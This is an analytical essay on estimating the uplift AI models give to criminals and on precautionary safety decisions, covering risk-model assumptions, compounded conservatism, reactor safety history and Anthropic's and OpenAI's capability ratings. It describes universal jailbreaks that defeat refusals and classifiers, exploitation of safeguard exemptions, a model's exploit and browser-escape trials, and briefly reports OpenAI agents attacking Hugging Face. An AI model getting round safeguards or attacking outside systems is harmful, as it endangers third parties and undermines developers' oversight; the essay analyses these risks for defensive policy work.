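The reasonable assumption is that novices can succeed only by spending at least two weeks on an attempt. It suits biological weapons, which Anthropic expects to take months, but not cyberattacks, where the AI agents in RAND's rerun solved every practice challenge in under an hour. For such threats, the model leaves out the quickest attempts and so understates the risk. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their kind of safety case is hard to make when a few requests are enough to cause serious harm.

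The model also assumes a fixed number of attempts, spread evenly over the year. This leaves out people who try only because the AI model exists. In the example, fifty newcomers willing to spend forty weeks would each have a 9% chance of success, and would add $45 million to an uplift of $50 million. Raising a to include them would correct only part of the error, because the calculation would still subtract a 4% chance of success without AI, when without AI they would not have tried. Safeguards may also deter some people altogether, particularly if the developer reports suspicious users to the police, in which case the fixed number overstates the risk. In principle, I worry more about leaving out newcomers than about leaving out deterrence, but only evidence about real attackers can show which effect is larger.

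Treating attempts as independent can make the estimated risk too low or too high. Attackers may learn from each other's successes, which would make later attempts more dangerous than estimated. A first attack may also alert the authorities and make later ones harder.

In this model, the assistant affects risk only by changing how long an attempt takes. A real assistant might also help an attacker choose a more damaging weapon or target, get by with less money, or avoid detection. The model leaves out these effects, so it understates the uplift. But it overstates the risk by treating a ban as only a delay, because a ban followed by a police visit could end the attempt.

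Another assumption is that attackers make the same requests in the same order as they would without safeguards, but take longer. Real attackers can look elsewhere for whatever the model refuses to provide, including in other AI models, so they may lose less time than the equation implies. This error understates the risk, although the red team can start with the easiest requests, which tends to overstate it.

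Finally, the model assumes that attackers want a fixed number of requests a day and gain nothing from making more. If a detailed plan from one long session were enough, the safeguards would have to hold every day to prevent the harm, and the model would understate the risk. Anthropic is not confident about whether a non-expert could benefit this much from a short interaction, but it expects sustained help to matter more. If that expectation is wrong, it is less confident in its safeguards.

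Clymer and colleagues recommend setting the daily number, Q, at an upper bound to be conservative. An upper bound is conservative in their test of how quickly the developer fixes weaknesses, because it lets testers get more answers before each fix. It has the opposite effect in the equation for p_post. If each request delays an attacker by half a day, needing four requests for a week's progress instead of two raises the delay from one day to two. A higher Q therefore makes the safeguards look stronger, so an assessor who wants a conservative result should also try a low value.

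More of these errors understate the risk than overstate it. Experts can compensate by choosing cautious values for the other inputs, but Clymer and colleagues warn that too much caution can lead to "crying wolf".

### When safeguards suddenly fail

A test before release can't show how long safeguards will last, since many more people will look for weaknesses afterwards. Clymer and colleagues therefore want the red team to keep testing the safeguards while the model is in use, so that the developer's estimate of risk stays up to date. They also simulate the sudden arrival of a universal jailbreak, a method that gets a model to answer any question as if it had no safeguards.

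In the simulation, attempts start at random times. On a chosen day, the safeguards stop working for everyone. Attackers who are partway through an attempt keep the chance of success they have built up, then progress as fast as they would with an unprotected model. The researchers run the simulation many times and track how the yearly rate of harm changes.

With the example inputs, the risk takes three months to exceed the developer's limit, because attackers need time to make use of the model. The developer has committed to correcting the problem within one month of identifying it, by repairing the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restricting access. That is soon enough in this example if the developer identifies the problem within the first two months.

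The three-group example shows why a quick response helps. An attacker who has the unprotected model for four weeks is 0.8 percentage points more likely to succeed than one who works for four weeks without it. At forty weeks, the difference is 8 points. Responding within a month does little good, however, if an attacker can finish in a few days. Clymer and colleagues leave such fast threats to future work and describe the one-month period as arbitrary.

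The simulation assumes that failed safeguards are completely useless, which is conservative. It also assumes that the failure doesn't change the number or timing of attempts, which is not conservative because news of the failure could attract a rush of attackers. Finally, it assumes that an attacker's pace depends only on the current chance of success and the model in use. This could understate the risk from someone who had been stuck on a few questions and could now move ahead quickly. The printed pseudo-code mistakenly counts progress made before the failure twice, which overstates the risk.

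Anthropic's experience offers a rough check on these assumptions. In 2025 the company expected highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available on at most one day in every five to ten. As of February 2026, it knew of none since introducing its upgraded classifiers in May 2025. It pays outside researchers up to $45,000 for each new universal jailbreak they report, and more than 100 took part in an average month. This bounty program is much like the continuous testing that Clymer and colleagues propose.

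The record is encouraging, but it covers only what Anthropic could find. The company also searched private spaces where people might trade jailbreaks and found none, but it concedes that it may have failed to get into the right ones. The jailbreaks that researchers reported privately took longer to fix than Anthropic had hoped. In limited testing, most of them seemed to make the model's answers worse, which would make them less useful to an attacker. Even so, having a working jailbreak on one day in ten would not mean a g of 0.1, because a project lasting months would include many such days.

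### How many people have no classifiers

The most cautious assumption is that no attacker encounters any safeguards, so g is 1. Anthropic's February 2026 report lets us compare this assumption with the number of people the company had exempted from its blocking classifiers. It exempted users, such as biologists, whose legitimate work the classifiers would obstruct. Anthropic's May 2025 safeguards report had already listed misuse of such exemptions as a possible threat.

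One large life-sciences company could use up to 10,000 exemptions, and a few hundred other users also had them. The third group was cleared government users of Claude Gov, for whom Anthropic set no maximum beyond its available capacity. Anthropic notes that millions of people hold the necessary clearances, but the number of actual users could be far smaller because they also need access to the isolated government networks.

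Since November 2025, Anthropic has exempted individual employees of large organisations from some safeguards if they can show a need, rather than exempting the whole organisation. It vets exempt users by hand, sets security requirements, and monitors how trusted customers use the model. Anthropic considers it "unlikely, though not implausible" that an attacker would exploit an exemption, either by gaining approval or through another customer's access.

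An assessor could treat exempt users as a separate group with g = 1 and give everyone else a lower value. Suppose ten of the 10,000 life-sciences users attempted misuse each year, which is probably far too many, and each spent forty weeks on it. In the three-group example, these ten would account for $8 million of uplift, compared with $200 million if no attacker met any safeguards. Assuming no safeguards for anyone could therefore overstate the uplift for ordinary crimes many times over.

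The conclusion is weaker for biological weapons. If an attack could do as much damage as COVID-19, even a tiny increase in one person's chance of success would add a lot of expected harm. Estimates of a novice's chance of success also don't apply to staff at a life-sciences company, who may need less help with basic techniques but are better able to use advanced help and spot wrong answers.

The published counts were also incomplete. The Next Web reports that the February report had not considered about 50,000 contractors with unfiltered access, and that Anthropic later corrected its rating of that period's risk from "very low" to "low".

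Exemptions have changed since February too. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) explains that Fable 5 passes requests on subjects such as virology and toxicology to a weaker model, Opus 5. A delay is a poor description of this safeguard. An attacker who doesn't get around it still has Opus 5's help, subject to that model's own safeguards, so treating the attacker as having no AI at all would miss part of the uplift.

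Anthropic also planned to give biology researchers fuller access through a trusted programme. By September, according to its *Made with Fable 5.1*, it was offering one model under two names. Fable 5.1 is available to everyone. Mythos 5.1 has safeguards that allow more work in cybersecurity and the life sciences, and is open only to members of trusted access programmes. To update the February figures, an assessor would now need to know how many people belong to those programmes and what each version still blocks.

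## How cautious assumptions multiply

Besides the assumption that no attacker meets any safeguards, a cautious estimate of uplift needs cautious values for how many people attempt the crime, how often they try, how much the model helps them and how much damage they do. Each value may be reasonable, but the formula multiplies them, so the product can be far more extreme than any one of them.

Suppose an estimate is the product of five independent factors, meaning that learning one is high gives no information about the others. An assessor is equally unsure about each factor and expresses it as a multiple of their best guess, so its median is 1. The uncertainty is lognormal, meaning the logarithm of each factor follows a bell curve, and the true value is as likely to be more than double the guess as less than half of it. With a log standard deviation of 1, each factor has a 5% chance of being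 more than 5.2 times the guess.

An assessor who wants only a 5% chance of understating the risk might set every factor to its 95th percentile, 5.2. The true 95th percentile of the product is much lower than the result, because five independent factors are very unlikely to be that high together. When independent factors multiply, their logarithms add, and the standard deviation of the sum grows only with the square root of the number of factors:

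five 95th percentiles multiplied = e^(1.645 × 5) ≈ 3,700

true 95th percentile of the product = e^(1.645 × √5) ≈ 40

mean of the product = e^(5/2) ≈ 12

The stacked value is 94 times the true 95th percentile and lies near the 99.99th, so there is about one chance in 8,500 that the truth is higher. If the median estimate were $1 million of harm a year, the assessor would report $3.7 billion instead of the intended $40 million. Setting each factor to its 77th percentile would have been enough to reach the product's 95th.

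Bogen (1994), in *A Note on Compounded Conservatism*, calls this effect "compounded conservatism" or "creeping safety". Its size depends on the number of inputs, how uncertain each one is, and which percentile the assessor picks.

Replacing every cautious value with a median would make the estimate too low. U is expected harm, which is a mean, and here a few very high outcomes pull the mean up to twelve times the median. Multiplying the means of independent factors gives the correct mean, so means are the better default for estimating U.

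### A clean-up target that moved

US environmental regulators ran into this problem when they assessed contaminated land. To estimate the cancer risk at a site, an assessor multiplies quantities such as the concentration of a chemical in the soil, the amount of soil a resident swallows and the number of years the resident stays. Under Superfund, the federal clean-up programme, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) decided that no more than 5–10% of the people potentially exposed should face a risk above its goal. According to *The magnitude of compounding conservatisms in Superfund risk assessments*, the agency's guidance combined so many conservative exposure values that clean-ups would have to go far beyond that standard.

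That article presents the view of critics at two private companies, but the five-factor example shows how easily the problem could arise. How much protection to require is a policy decision. The EPA had made that decision openly, but a list of technical defaults could then change the level of protection without anyone deciding to change it.

Some members of a National Academies committee wanted the EPA to give equal weight to scientific plausibility and conservatism when judging its default assumptions. Checking the defaults one at a time would not have caught the problem, because five 95th percentiles could each be plausible and conservative, and their product would still be implausible.

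### When stacking exaggerates less

*Measures of Compounding Conservatism in Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Cullen, 1994) examined five published simulations and simple products of lognormal factors. The effect of compounding cautious assumptions was dramatic in some cases and less notable in others.

| Five factors, each with median 1 | 95th percentiles multiplied | True 95th percentile | Ratio | Mean |
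|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent and equally uncertain | 3,700 | 40 | 94 | 12 |
| Correlation of 0.5 between the logarithms of every pair | 3,700 | 580 | 6.4 | 1,800 |
| All rise and fall together | 3,700 | 3,700 | 1 | 270,000 |
| Independent, one much more uncertain than the others | 140 | 40 | 3.5 | 12 |

In the last row, one factor has a log standard deviation of 2.2 and the other four have 0.2. Almost all the uncertainty comes from that one factor, so cautious values for the other four add little. An assessor here would do better to spend time measuring the uncertain factor than arguing about the rest.

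If all five factors rise and fall together, stacking their 95th percentiles gives exactly the 95th percentile of the result. Factors in misuse often do rise together. A crime that becomes easier and more profitable will probably attract more attempts, and attackers patient enough to get past safeguards may also be the ones who can do most with the model's help. In the earlier example with three groups of attackers, only a tenth of attempts benefited from the protected model, and the average gain without safeguards was 2 percentage points. Multiplying those two figures gives an uplift of $20 million, but the correct figure was $50 million because the patient attackers gained more than average.

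Dependence also raises the mean substantially. With a correlation of 0.5, the mean is well above the 95th percentile, because most of the expected harm comes from rare cases in which all the factors are high at once. The exact means in the table are too extreme for real attacks, since a success rate can't exceed 100%. But an assessor who wrongly treats linked factors as independent can greatly understate expected harm, and checking the 95th percentile won't reveal the error.

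Some factors move in opposite directions. Defenders may spend more as losses grow, and the most damaging attacks may be the hardest to complete. In those cases, stacking cautious assumptions inflates the final estimate even more than it does when the factors are independent.

If a factor has a maximum value, there is a limit to how much a cautious assumption about it can exaggerate the estimate. The effective use share, g, can't exceed 1, so if its true value is 0.5, assuming 1 only doubles the estimate. In the three-group example, where g was 0.25, assuming 1 quadruples it. If nearly every attacker already gets the full benefit, as might happen with a model whose weights are public, assuming 1 barely changes the estimate. But if the true share is one in a thousand, it inflates the estimate a thousandfold.

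### Bounding estimates and best estimates

A bounding estimate is meant to be higher than the true risk, while a best estimate is meant to be as close to it as possible. Under EPA guidance, assessors use high-end default values to protect health and can use values near the average to describe typical exposure. Nuclear engineers found that mistaking one kind of estimate for the other causes a lot of confusion.

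*The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) describes a 1957 study of a hypothetical worst-case reactor accident in which both the emergency cooling and the containment failed. The study estimated 3,400 deaths and $7 billion in property damage, but could not reliably estimate how likely the accident was. Opponents of nuclear power seized on the figures. An update in the 1960s produced worse figures because reactors had grown. The first estimates of the probability of a major accident varied enormously. One contractor estimated at most one in 500 years of reactor operation, while another set of estimates ranged from one in 100 million years to one in 10 quadrillion.

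The government then commissioned a best estimate, the *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400), which the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published in 1975. The study aimed to be "realistic", unlike earlier studies, which it said had "deliberately maximized" the consequences. It put the chance of a core melting at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. The largest accident it considered would kill 3,300 people in the short term, nearly as many as in the 1957 study. Unlike the 1957 study, it also estimated the probability of such an accident, at about one in a billion.

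An official review, *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978), found that WASH-1400 had not met its aim of being realistic. The reviewers took "realistic" to mean free of systematic bias in either direction. They found that the regulators' habitual caution had influenced the choice of uncertain values throughout, and that the study left out operators' ability to improvise during an accident. Other weaknesses lowered the estimate, including poor treatment of failures with a common cause. The reviewers couldn't tell whether the final probability was too high or too low. They were sure only that the study's stated uncertainty, a factor of five either way, was too small.

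The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which is funded by electric utilities, was more confident. Its reply, *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, maintained that the results were probably quite pessimistic and that, if they were too optimistic, it was by a factor of less than four. Utilities with nuclear plants had an interest in that conclusion, but the dispute was possible only because WASH-1400 had mixed cautious inputs with realistic ones. If the inputs had been all cautious or all best estimates, readers would at least have known whether to expect a cautious answer or a best estimate.

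Errors on the cautious side can also escape challenge. WASH-1400 "smoothed" its results by adding a tenth of each accident category's probability to the neighbouring categories, which raised the estimated risk. Lewis and colleagues called this "plain wrong" and said it would have caused an outcry if it had lowered the risk. Reviewers of AI risk estimates could let similar errors pass, since few people want to be the person who argued for a less cautious number.

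The NRC partly rejected WASH-1400 in 1979, but Wellock considers the study eventually vindicated because it had identified weaknesses that led to the Three Mile Island accident that year. NRC regulation now combines calculated probabilities with engineering judgement. Lewis and colleagues thought WASH-1400 was better at comparing accident sequences than at estimating absolute probabilities. A model of AI misuse may be useful in the same way, by showing which factor matters most even when nobody can trust the total.

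### Sampling, and what it can't repair

Monte Carlo sampling avoids stacking. The assessor gives each factor a distribution, or range of possible values with probabilities attached, and a computer draws one value from each and multiplies them. The computer repeats this many thousands of times, and the value that 95% of the products fall below is the estimated 95th percentile. In the independent five-factor case, this is about 40, because all five values are rarely high at once. If factors are linked, the computer must draw their values in a way that preserves the link.

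Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, apply this method to AI misuse. They divide risk into the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the chance of success and the damage per success. Experts give a most likely value and a range for each quantity, and the simulation carries these ranges through to the total. A reader can then take the mean or any percentile of the total, so the choice of how cautious to be comes at the end and is visible to everyone.

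The simulation treats a distribution the same way whether it came from a thousand measurements or from a guess. WASH-1400, for example, estimated the chance that three neighbouring control rods, which slow or stop the nuclear reaction, would fail together. The chance that a single rod would fail was about one in 10,000. The chance of all three failing together would be one in a trillion if rods always failed independently, but one in a million if one failure in a hundred disabled all three.

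WASH-1400 treated these two results as the ends of a lognormal distribution and took the middle, one in a billion. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of this procedure "boggles the mind". They pointed out that a normal distribution, which was no better justified, would have given roughly one in a million, about a thousand times higher.

They were less worried about the lognormal curves that the study had fitted to actual data, because they thought even the poor fits caused errors of no more than a factor of two or three. The shape of a distribution matters most when there are few observations to constrain it, as is usually the case when estimating how many people would misuse an unreleased model.

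A shared default distribution doesn't solve this. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory researchers expected default distributions to make environmental assessments easier to perform and review, as default values had. They tried the idea on body weight and length of exposure. Researchers can survey people's weights, but they can't survey the number of would-be bioterrorists. A default distribution for that number would make assessments consistent, but they could all be wrong. When data are too thin, Lewis and colleagues preferred to give upper and lower bounds and show how those bounds change with the method, provided they are narrow enough to be useful.

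### Caution about a difference

The estimate rises with every factor discussed so far, but it falls as the baseline success rate, p0, rises, because uplift depends on p1 − p0. A cautious estimate of uplift therefore assumes a high success rate with the model (p1) and a low one without it (p0).

In the base case, the best estimates were 1% without the model and 3% with it, for an uplift of $200 million. Suppose the plausible ranges are 0.5% to 2.5% without the model and 2% to 4% with it. An assessor who believes that overestimating attackers is always safe would take the upper end of both ranges. That gives a difference of 1.5 points and an uplift of $150 million, which is below the best estimate even though both inputs were cautious about harm. A cautious estimate of uplift uses 0.5% without the model and 4% with it, which gives $350 million.

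Evidence that attacks are easier than experts believe, such as Breivik's bomb, lowers the estimated uplift if it leads an assessor to raise p0 but not p1. A cautious estimate of the total harm from attacks would use a high p0, while a cautious estimate of what a new model adds would use a low one, so a single "conservative" baseline can't serve both.

Choosing 0.5% for the success rate without the model (p0) and 4% for the rate with it can itself stack cautious assumptions. Together, these values imply that the model makes success eight times as likely. Much of the uncertainty about both rates comes from the difficulty of the crime, and a crime that is harder than expected should lower both. Experts could avoid combinations they don't believe in by estimating p0 first, then estimating how much the model would add if that value were correct.

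### A worst case with something missing

Setting every listed factor to its worst value gives an upper bound only if the list is complete. The base case already assumes the maximum effective use share but leaves out newcomers, and 200 attempts by newcomers would add $60 million to its $200 million estimate. With the cautious rates of 0.5% and 4%, the estimate without newcomers rises to $350 million, and the same 200 attempts would add $80 million. A more cautious p1 makes the omission larger because the higher success rate applies to newcomers too.

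Exaggeration elsewhere in the model may make up for what it leaves out, but an assessor can check this only by estimating the missing term. An assessor who has that estimate has no reason to leave it out of the model.

WASH-1400 had the same weakness. It conceded that nobody could prove it had covered every accident, but considered it unlikely to have missed one that would significantly change the overall risk. In March 1975, months before its publication, a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama disabled several safety systems that were supposed to fail independently. The study added an appendix analyzing the fire, but Lewis and colleagues noted that a reader would not have learned from it that fire was an important cause of accidents.

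The fire was a common-cause failure, in which one event defeats several protections at once. Suppose an accident requires three failures, each with a chance of one in a hundred. If they are independent, the chance of all three is one in a million. If one in every hundred of the first failures also causes the other two, the chance of all three rises to about one in 10,000. A universal jailbreak could likewise defeat a model's refusals and the developer's blocking classifiers together. Multiplying the separate failure rates of those safeguards would then greatly understate the risk, even if the developer had measured each one cautiously.

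### Where the comparison with reactors fails

Reactor analysts lacked experience of core melts, but they had records of pump, valve and switch failures, some from other industries. Operators could also investigate near misses. In the example of three independent failures, the first two would occur together about a hundred times for every full accident. But criminals have no reason to report failed attempts, so an AI assessor may never learn how often an attack nearly succeeded.

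Experts also have less evidence on which to base their judgements. Lewis and colleagues defended the use of subjective probabilities by comparing them with racecourse odds, which match the results remarkably well over time. They worried mainly about cases where the experts had no experience. Bettors find out within minutes whether they were right, but Murray and colleagues acknowledge that there are few data on realised harms directly linked to AI. Murray and colleagues make an exception for biological weapons, where the lack of recent attacks sets an upper limit on the risk. That limit can be loose. If attacks happened at random at a constant rate, three years without one would rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about one a year. Those three years would also be weak evidence about the risk from a more capable model released in the fourth.

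Attackers also adapt to the defences they meet, unlike a mechanical part such as a valve. A classifier that stops 99% of a test set may stop far fewer real requests once attackers have found and shared the remaining 1%. Blocking one model may send them to another, and news of a successful crime may inspire imitators. The safeguards being assessed can therefore change several factors in the formula at once. A distribution that accurately describes last year's attackers could give wrong estimates as soon as one of them publishes a working jailbreak.

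## Deciding when harm cannot be ruled out

Even a good estimate of uplift doesn't settle what a developer should do. A developer can believe its model probably won't help anyone build a weapon and still have good reason to add safeguards, because the harm would be enormous if that belief were wrong. The developer doesn't need to exaggerate the estimate to justify them, and exaggerating can lead to a worse decision.

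### The expected-loss rule

A simple rule for such decisions is to take a precaution if

q × A > C

Here q is the probability that the model has the dangerous ability, A is the loss that the precaution would prevent if the model has it, and C is the loss that the precaution would cause, including any useful work it blocks. A is small if attackers could get the same help from another company's model, because the precaution would then prevent little loss.

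In a hypothetical case, a model with the dangerous ability would cause $500 million of extra harm in a year if the developer released it without safeguards. Safeguards would cost $20 million and prevent $300 million of that harm. Holding the model back for the year would prevent all of it but forgo $120 million in benefits. If the model lacks the ability, it causes no extra harm. The table gives the average gain or loss from each decision, compared with releasing the model without safeguards.

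| Decision | q = 2% | q = 10% | q = 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release without safeguards | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Release with safeguards | −$14 million | +$10 million | +$160 million |
| Hold back for a year | −$110 million | −$70 million | +$180 million |

Even if the probability that the model is harmful (q) is only 10%, releasing it with safeguards is the best choice. Safeguards are worth adding whenever q is above about 7%, and holding the model back is better only when q is above 50%.

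Suppose the best estimate is 10% but the assessor reports 60% to be on the safe side. The developer holds the model back and loses $70 million on average, when releasing it with safeguards would have gained $10 million. Reporting 30% would not have changed the decision, because releasing with safeguards is also the best choice at 30%. An exaggerated estimate changes the decision only if it crosses a threshold between choices, but an assessor who doesn't know the developer's costs can't tell where those thresholds are.

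The severity of the harm is already part of A, so raising q because the harm would be terrible counts that severity twice. Multiplying several cautious values together to get A similarly distorts the choice. A developer that wants to be more cautious than the rule requires can say so openly, for example by promising to add safeguards at half the break-even probability.

### Precautionary ratings in practice

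Developers have usually explained their decisions without giving a probability. They test the model against a capability threshold, and if the results don't show that it is safely below, they say "we cannot rule it out" and assume by default that the model has crossed the threshold.

According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the model before Claude Opus 4 had shown some improvement on tasks related to biological weapons. Before Opus 4 was ready, the company therefore decided to give it stronger protections, known as ASL-3, even if it had not yet determined that they were necessary. It wanted to have the protections ready in advance and to gain experience running them. Opus 4 then did clearly better than its predecessor on some of the tests, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Anthropic could not rule out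 the need for the stronger protections, so it released the model with them in May 2025.

Anthropic's classifiers blocked only a narrow range of information, at first only about biological weapons. Anthropic did not design them to stop people finding single well-known facts, such as the chemical formula of sarin. It expected some false alarms, offered exemptions to vetted customers, and tightened security around the model's weights. It also said it might return to its ordinary protections if Opus 4 turned out not to need more.

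Later evidence did not settle the matter. The large laboratory trial of mid-2025 models found no clear effect on its main measure. In September 2025 Anthropic still called the decision precautionary, and acknowledged that its staff disagreed about how large the risk was and whether anyone could estimate it meaningfully. Ten months later it was applying similar reasoning to Claude Opus 5.

OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, which can browse websites and run code for its user. OpenAI treated the agent as "High" in biology and chemistry, although the company had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The rating triggered extra safeguards. Fortune (2025) reports that these included refusing suspicious prompts and flagging potentially unsafe requests for experts to review. One OpenAI employee said publicly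 that he couldn't be sure of the danger, but that releasing the model without such measures would have been "deeply irresponsible".

*Risky Business*, from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, described the rating as a significant step. An independent commentary, *ChatGPT Agent*, said that the model performed similarly to earlier ones such as o3, which OpenAI had placed below High. If so, better test scores can't fully explain the change of rating. The new tools might explain it, since a system that can carry out research over many steps could help an attacker in ways that a set of questions doesn't measure. OpenAI may also have become less willing to rely on an inconclusive result.

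OpenAI later used almost the same words about GPT-5, and by February 2026 it was routinely treating its recent models as High in biology.

### OpenAI's two cyber decisions

In February 2026 OpenAI extended the precaution to cyberattacks with GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programming. A model is High in this field if it removes the bottlenecks that stop attackers working at a larger scale, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains that the company used three tests. It expected any High model to pass all three, but a model could also pass them without being High.

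GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three. In simulated attacks on computer networks, it completed 12 of 15 scenarios, compared with 8 for the previous Codex model. OpenAI counted a scenario as complete if at least one of 16 tries succeeded. But when Irregular, an outside security lab, tested the model on planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks, it solved none of the challenges. In Irregular's tests of finding vulnerabilities and evading detection, it scored about the same as the previous Codex model, which OpenAI had not rated High.

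OpenAI could have used these three tests to show that a model was below the threshold, but not that it was above it. As models improve, they will all pass the tests, and every new model will get the precautionary rating until someone devises a harder test.

The February restrictions were fairly mild. Logged-in users kept access to the model's cyber abilities by default, but OpenAI monitored them and required those who often did high-risk work to verify their identity. It also sent some high-risk requests to a less capable model. In August, OpenAI wrote that it had assessed a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at the High level. In September, it still described the February model only as one it had "treated as" High, so it seems to have remained unsure about that model.

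In August OpenAI faced the same question about an unreleased model, GPT-6 Astra, at the next level up, "Critical". A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended, critical systems without human help, or can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a goal. On 7 August, after a few days of tests, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra met this definition. Most of the immediate restrictions applied to OpenAI's own staff. The company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls, and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training.

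OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites another reason for caution that month besides the possible Critical rating. OpenAI agents, not including Astra, had attacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after that incident, so the pause shouldn't be attributed entirely to the precautionary rating.

On 1 September OpenAI designated Astra as Critical, and its *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the further evidence. Astra had scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI suspected that some of the material had been in the model's training data. It therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws in a web browser component that had been made public more recently. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test, and found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led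 trials, it also broke out of a well-defended browser to run commands on the computer, and gained full control of a well-defended operating system. OpenAI planned to give only a small group of testers access to Astra's advanced cyber abilities at first, and to add more people doing defensive work later.

OpenAI's doubt about Astra lasted 25 days, whereas Anthropic's doubt about biological weapons has lasted more than a year, partly because of what each company could test. Security experts can safely let a model attack real software on their own machines, but nobody can let volunteers try to build a biological weapon.

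A short delay can be worthwhile when tests are likely to show whether the model is dangerous, even if a year's delay is not. In the invented case with q = 10%, the best decision without that knowledge is worth $10 million. A developer that knew for certain whether the model was dangerous would release a harmless model freely and hold back a dangerous one, which would be worth $38 million on average. Finding out is therefore worth up to $28 million, while holding the model back for a month costs about $10 million. If no test can give an answer, the only benefit of the delay is a month without the risk of the model being misused.

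### The case for a cautious default

Cautious defaults are most valuable when a mistake would be permanent. A developer can relax an unnecessary classifier later, but it can't undo a pandemic or recall weights that people have already copied. Anthropic describes biological misuse as a low-probability, high-impact risk. For such a risk, even a small q can justify safeguards that impose as little burden as the ones it chose.

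Feedback is also slow. If a weapons project takes months, a few weeks without incident after a model's release provide little reassurance, and an attack might be the first clear evidence that the developer was wrong. A company that waits for proof will also have to build its safeguards in a hurry. Anthropic started early, which gave it time to find weaknesses in its classifiers while the danger was still uncertain.

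People who want to release a model may also be biased when they interpret ambiguous results. Two US non-profits, the Center for Democracy & Technology and the research institute Data & Society, commented jointly on the initial draft of NIST's guideline on misuse. They expect a developer's staff to have strong incentives, and perhaps to face pressure, to interpret unclear results as showing little risk, and they think this can bias even well-intentioned experts. A cautious default weakens that incentive, because an unclear result no longer lets the company release the model without stronger safeguards.

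This is a good argument for cautious defaults, but the company still chooses the tests, sets the threshold and decides whether a result is unclear. CDT and Data & Society therefore recommend consulting outside experts as well.

### The case against it

The most immediate drawback of safeguards is that they block legitimate work. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately intended, and warned that they could stop legitimate cyber defence and even interrupt long tasks with no obvious connection to security. C should include all of these effects. If a safeguard delays the people repairing software more than it delays the people attacking it, it may increase the harm it was supposed to prevent. In biology, vaccine researchers may ask some of the same questions as an attacker.

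Developers can reduce this burden while keeping the precaution if they restrict narrowly and vet people who need more access. Anthropic and OpenAI both did this, though attackers can also exploit exemptions. A cautious rating is much easier to defend when it leads to a narrow classifier than when it keeps a model off the market.

A cautious default can also damage a developer's credibility. Clymer and colleagues raised this danger of "crying wolf", along with unnecessary burdens on AI companies. If developers announce a possible catastrophe with every release and none follows, the public and the companies' own staff may stop paying attention.

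The best reply is that false alarms are a normal result of following the expected-loss rule. A developer that adds safeguards whenever q is 10% will be wrong about nine models in ten, but adding the safeguards will still have been the right decision each time. Outsiders can't distinguish this from careless alarm, though, unless the developer said beforehand that the alarm was probably false. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex was clear about the doubt, but the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, was not when he announced on X that this was its first model that "hits 'high'" for cybersecurity (Fortune, 2026). If the model later proves to have been below the threshold, people who read only his post will reasonably conclude that the company made a false claim.

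Developers could also protect their credibility by stating what evidence would lead them to lift a precaution, and by actually lifting some. Anthropic said in 2025 that it might remove the ASL-3 protections from Opus 4. If it had done so and published its reasons, it would have shown that precautions can be lifted as well as imposed.

Another objection is that "cannot rule out" doesn't rank risks. It can describe both a model with an 8% chance of being dangerous and one with a 45% chance. In the invented case, safeguards are the best choice for both, so the label is good enough for that decision. But safeguards would avoid $24 million of expected harm from one model and $135 million from the other, and a company with few security staff needs to know which model poses the greater risk. A government deciding whether to spend money on biological or cyber defence faces the same problem. I find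 this the most serious of the objections because better communication can't fix it; someone has to make at least a rough estimate of q.

CDT and Data & Society are wary of relying only on numbers here, because numbers can give a false sense of precision. However, the rule does not require an exact figure. Experts in the invented case need only judge whether q is below 7%, above 50% or in between, and they may well be able to agree on that when they can't agree on a figure.

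### Should benefits count?

CDT and Data & Society also object to rules that ignore a model's benefits. They point out that some risks may have no effective safeguards, particularly once a developer has published the weights. Readers of NIST's draft could conclude that a developer must withhold the model in such cases, even if its benefits clearly outweigh the remaining risk. The two groups want developers to set their risk tolerance after learning what the model can do, how well safeguards work and what they cost, and to revise it as they learn more. The expected-loss rule gives the same answer, since lost benefits are part of C.

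The best reply is that the developer does the weighing, and it receives the revenue from a release while strangers bear most of the harm from an attack. If it can set its tolerance for risk after seeing the results, it can always find enough benefit to justify releasing a model it has just spent heavily to build. A threshold fixed in advance is cruder but harder for the developer to adjust in its own favour. CDT and Data & Society themselves warn that developers may overestimate the benefits or fail to explain them properly.

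Their remedy is for developers to document how they weighed risks, costs and benefits, and what threshold they arrived at. They found no detailed account of this weighing in the frameworks that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published at the time. Publishing the calculation would let outsiders see which assumption the decision depends on, though it wouldn't remove the conflict of interest. A reasonable compromise is to require the developer to do the calculation and publish it once the fixed threshold is reached, then use the result to decide what the developer does next.

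### How the wording of a threshold moves the default

A cautious default also depends on what the developer has to rule out. Anthropic's CB-2 threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons used to cover models that could "significantly help" threat actors. According to The Next Web, it now covers models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic concluded that its models may give the relevant attackers significant uplift but do not meet the new threshold. Under the old wording, the company probably could not have ruled CB-2 out.

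The new wording changes what testers have to show. Suppose a weapons project needs five specialist skills. Testers can rule out that a model can substitute for the specialist by showing that it fails badly at one of the five, but to rule out that it significantly helps, they would have to show that it adds little to each of them. The same test results can therefore rule out substitution without ruling out significant help.

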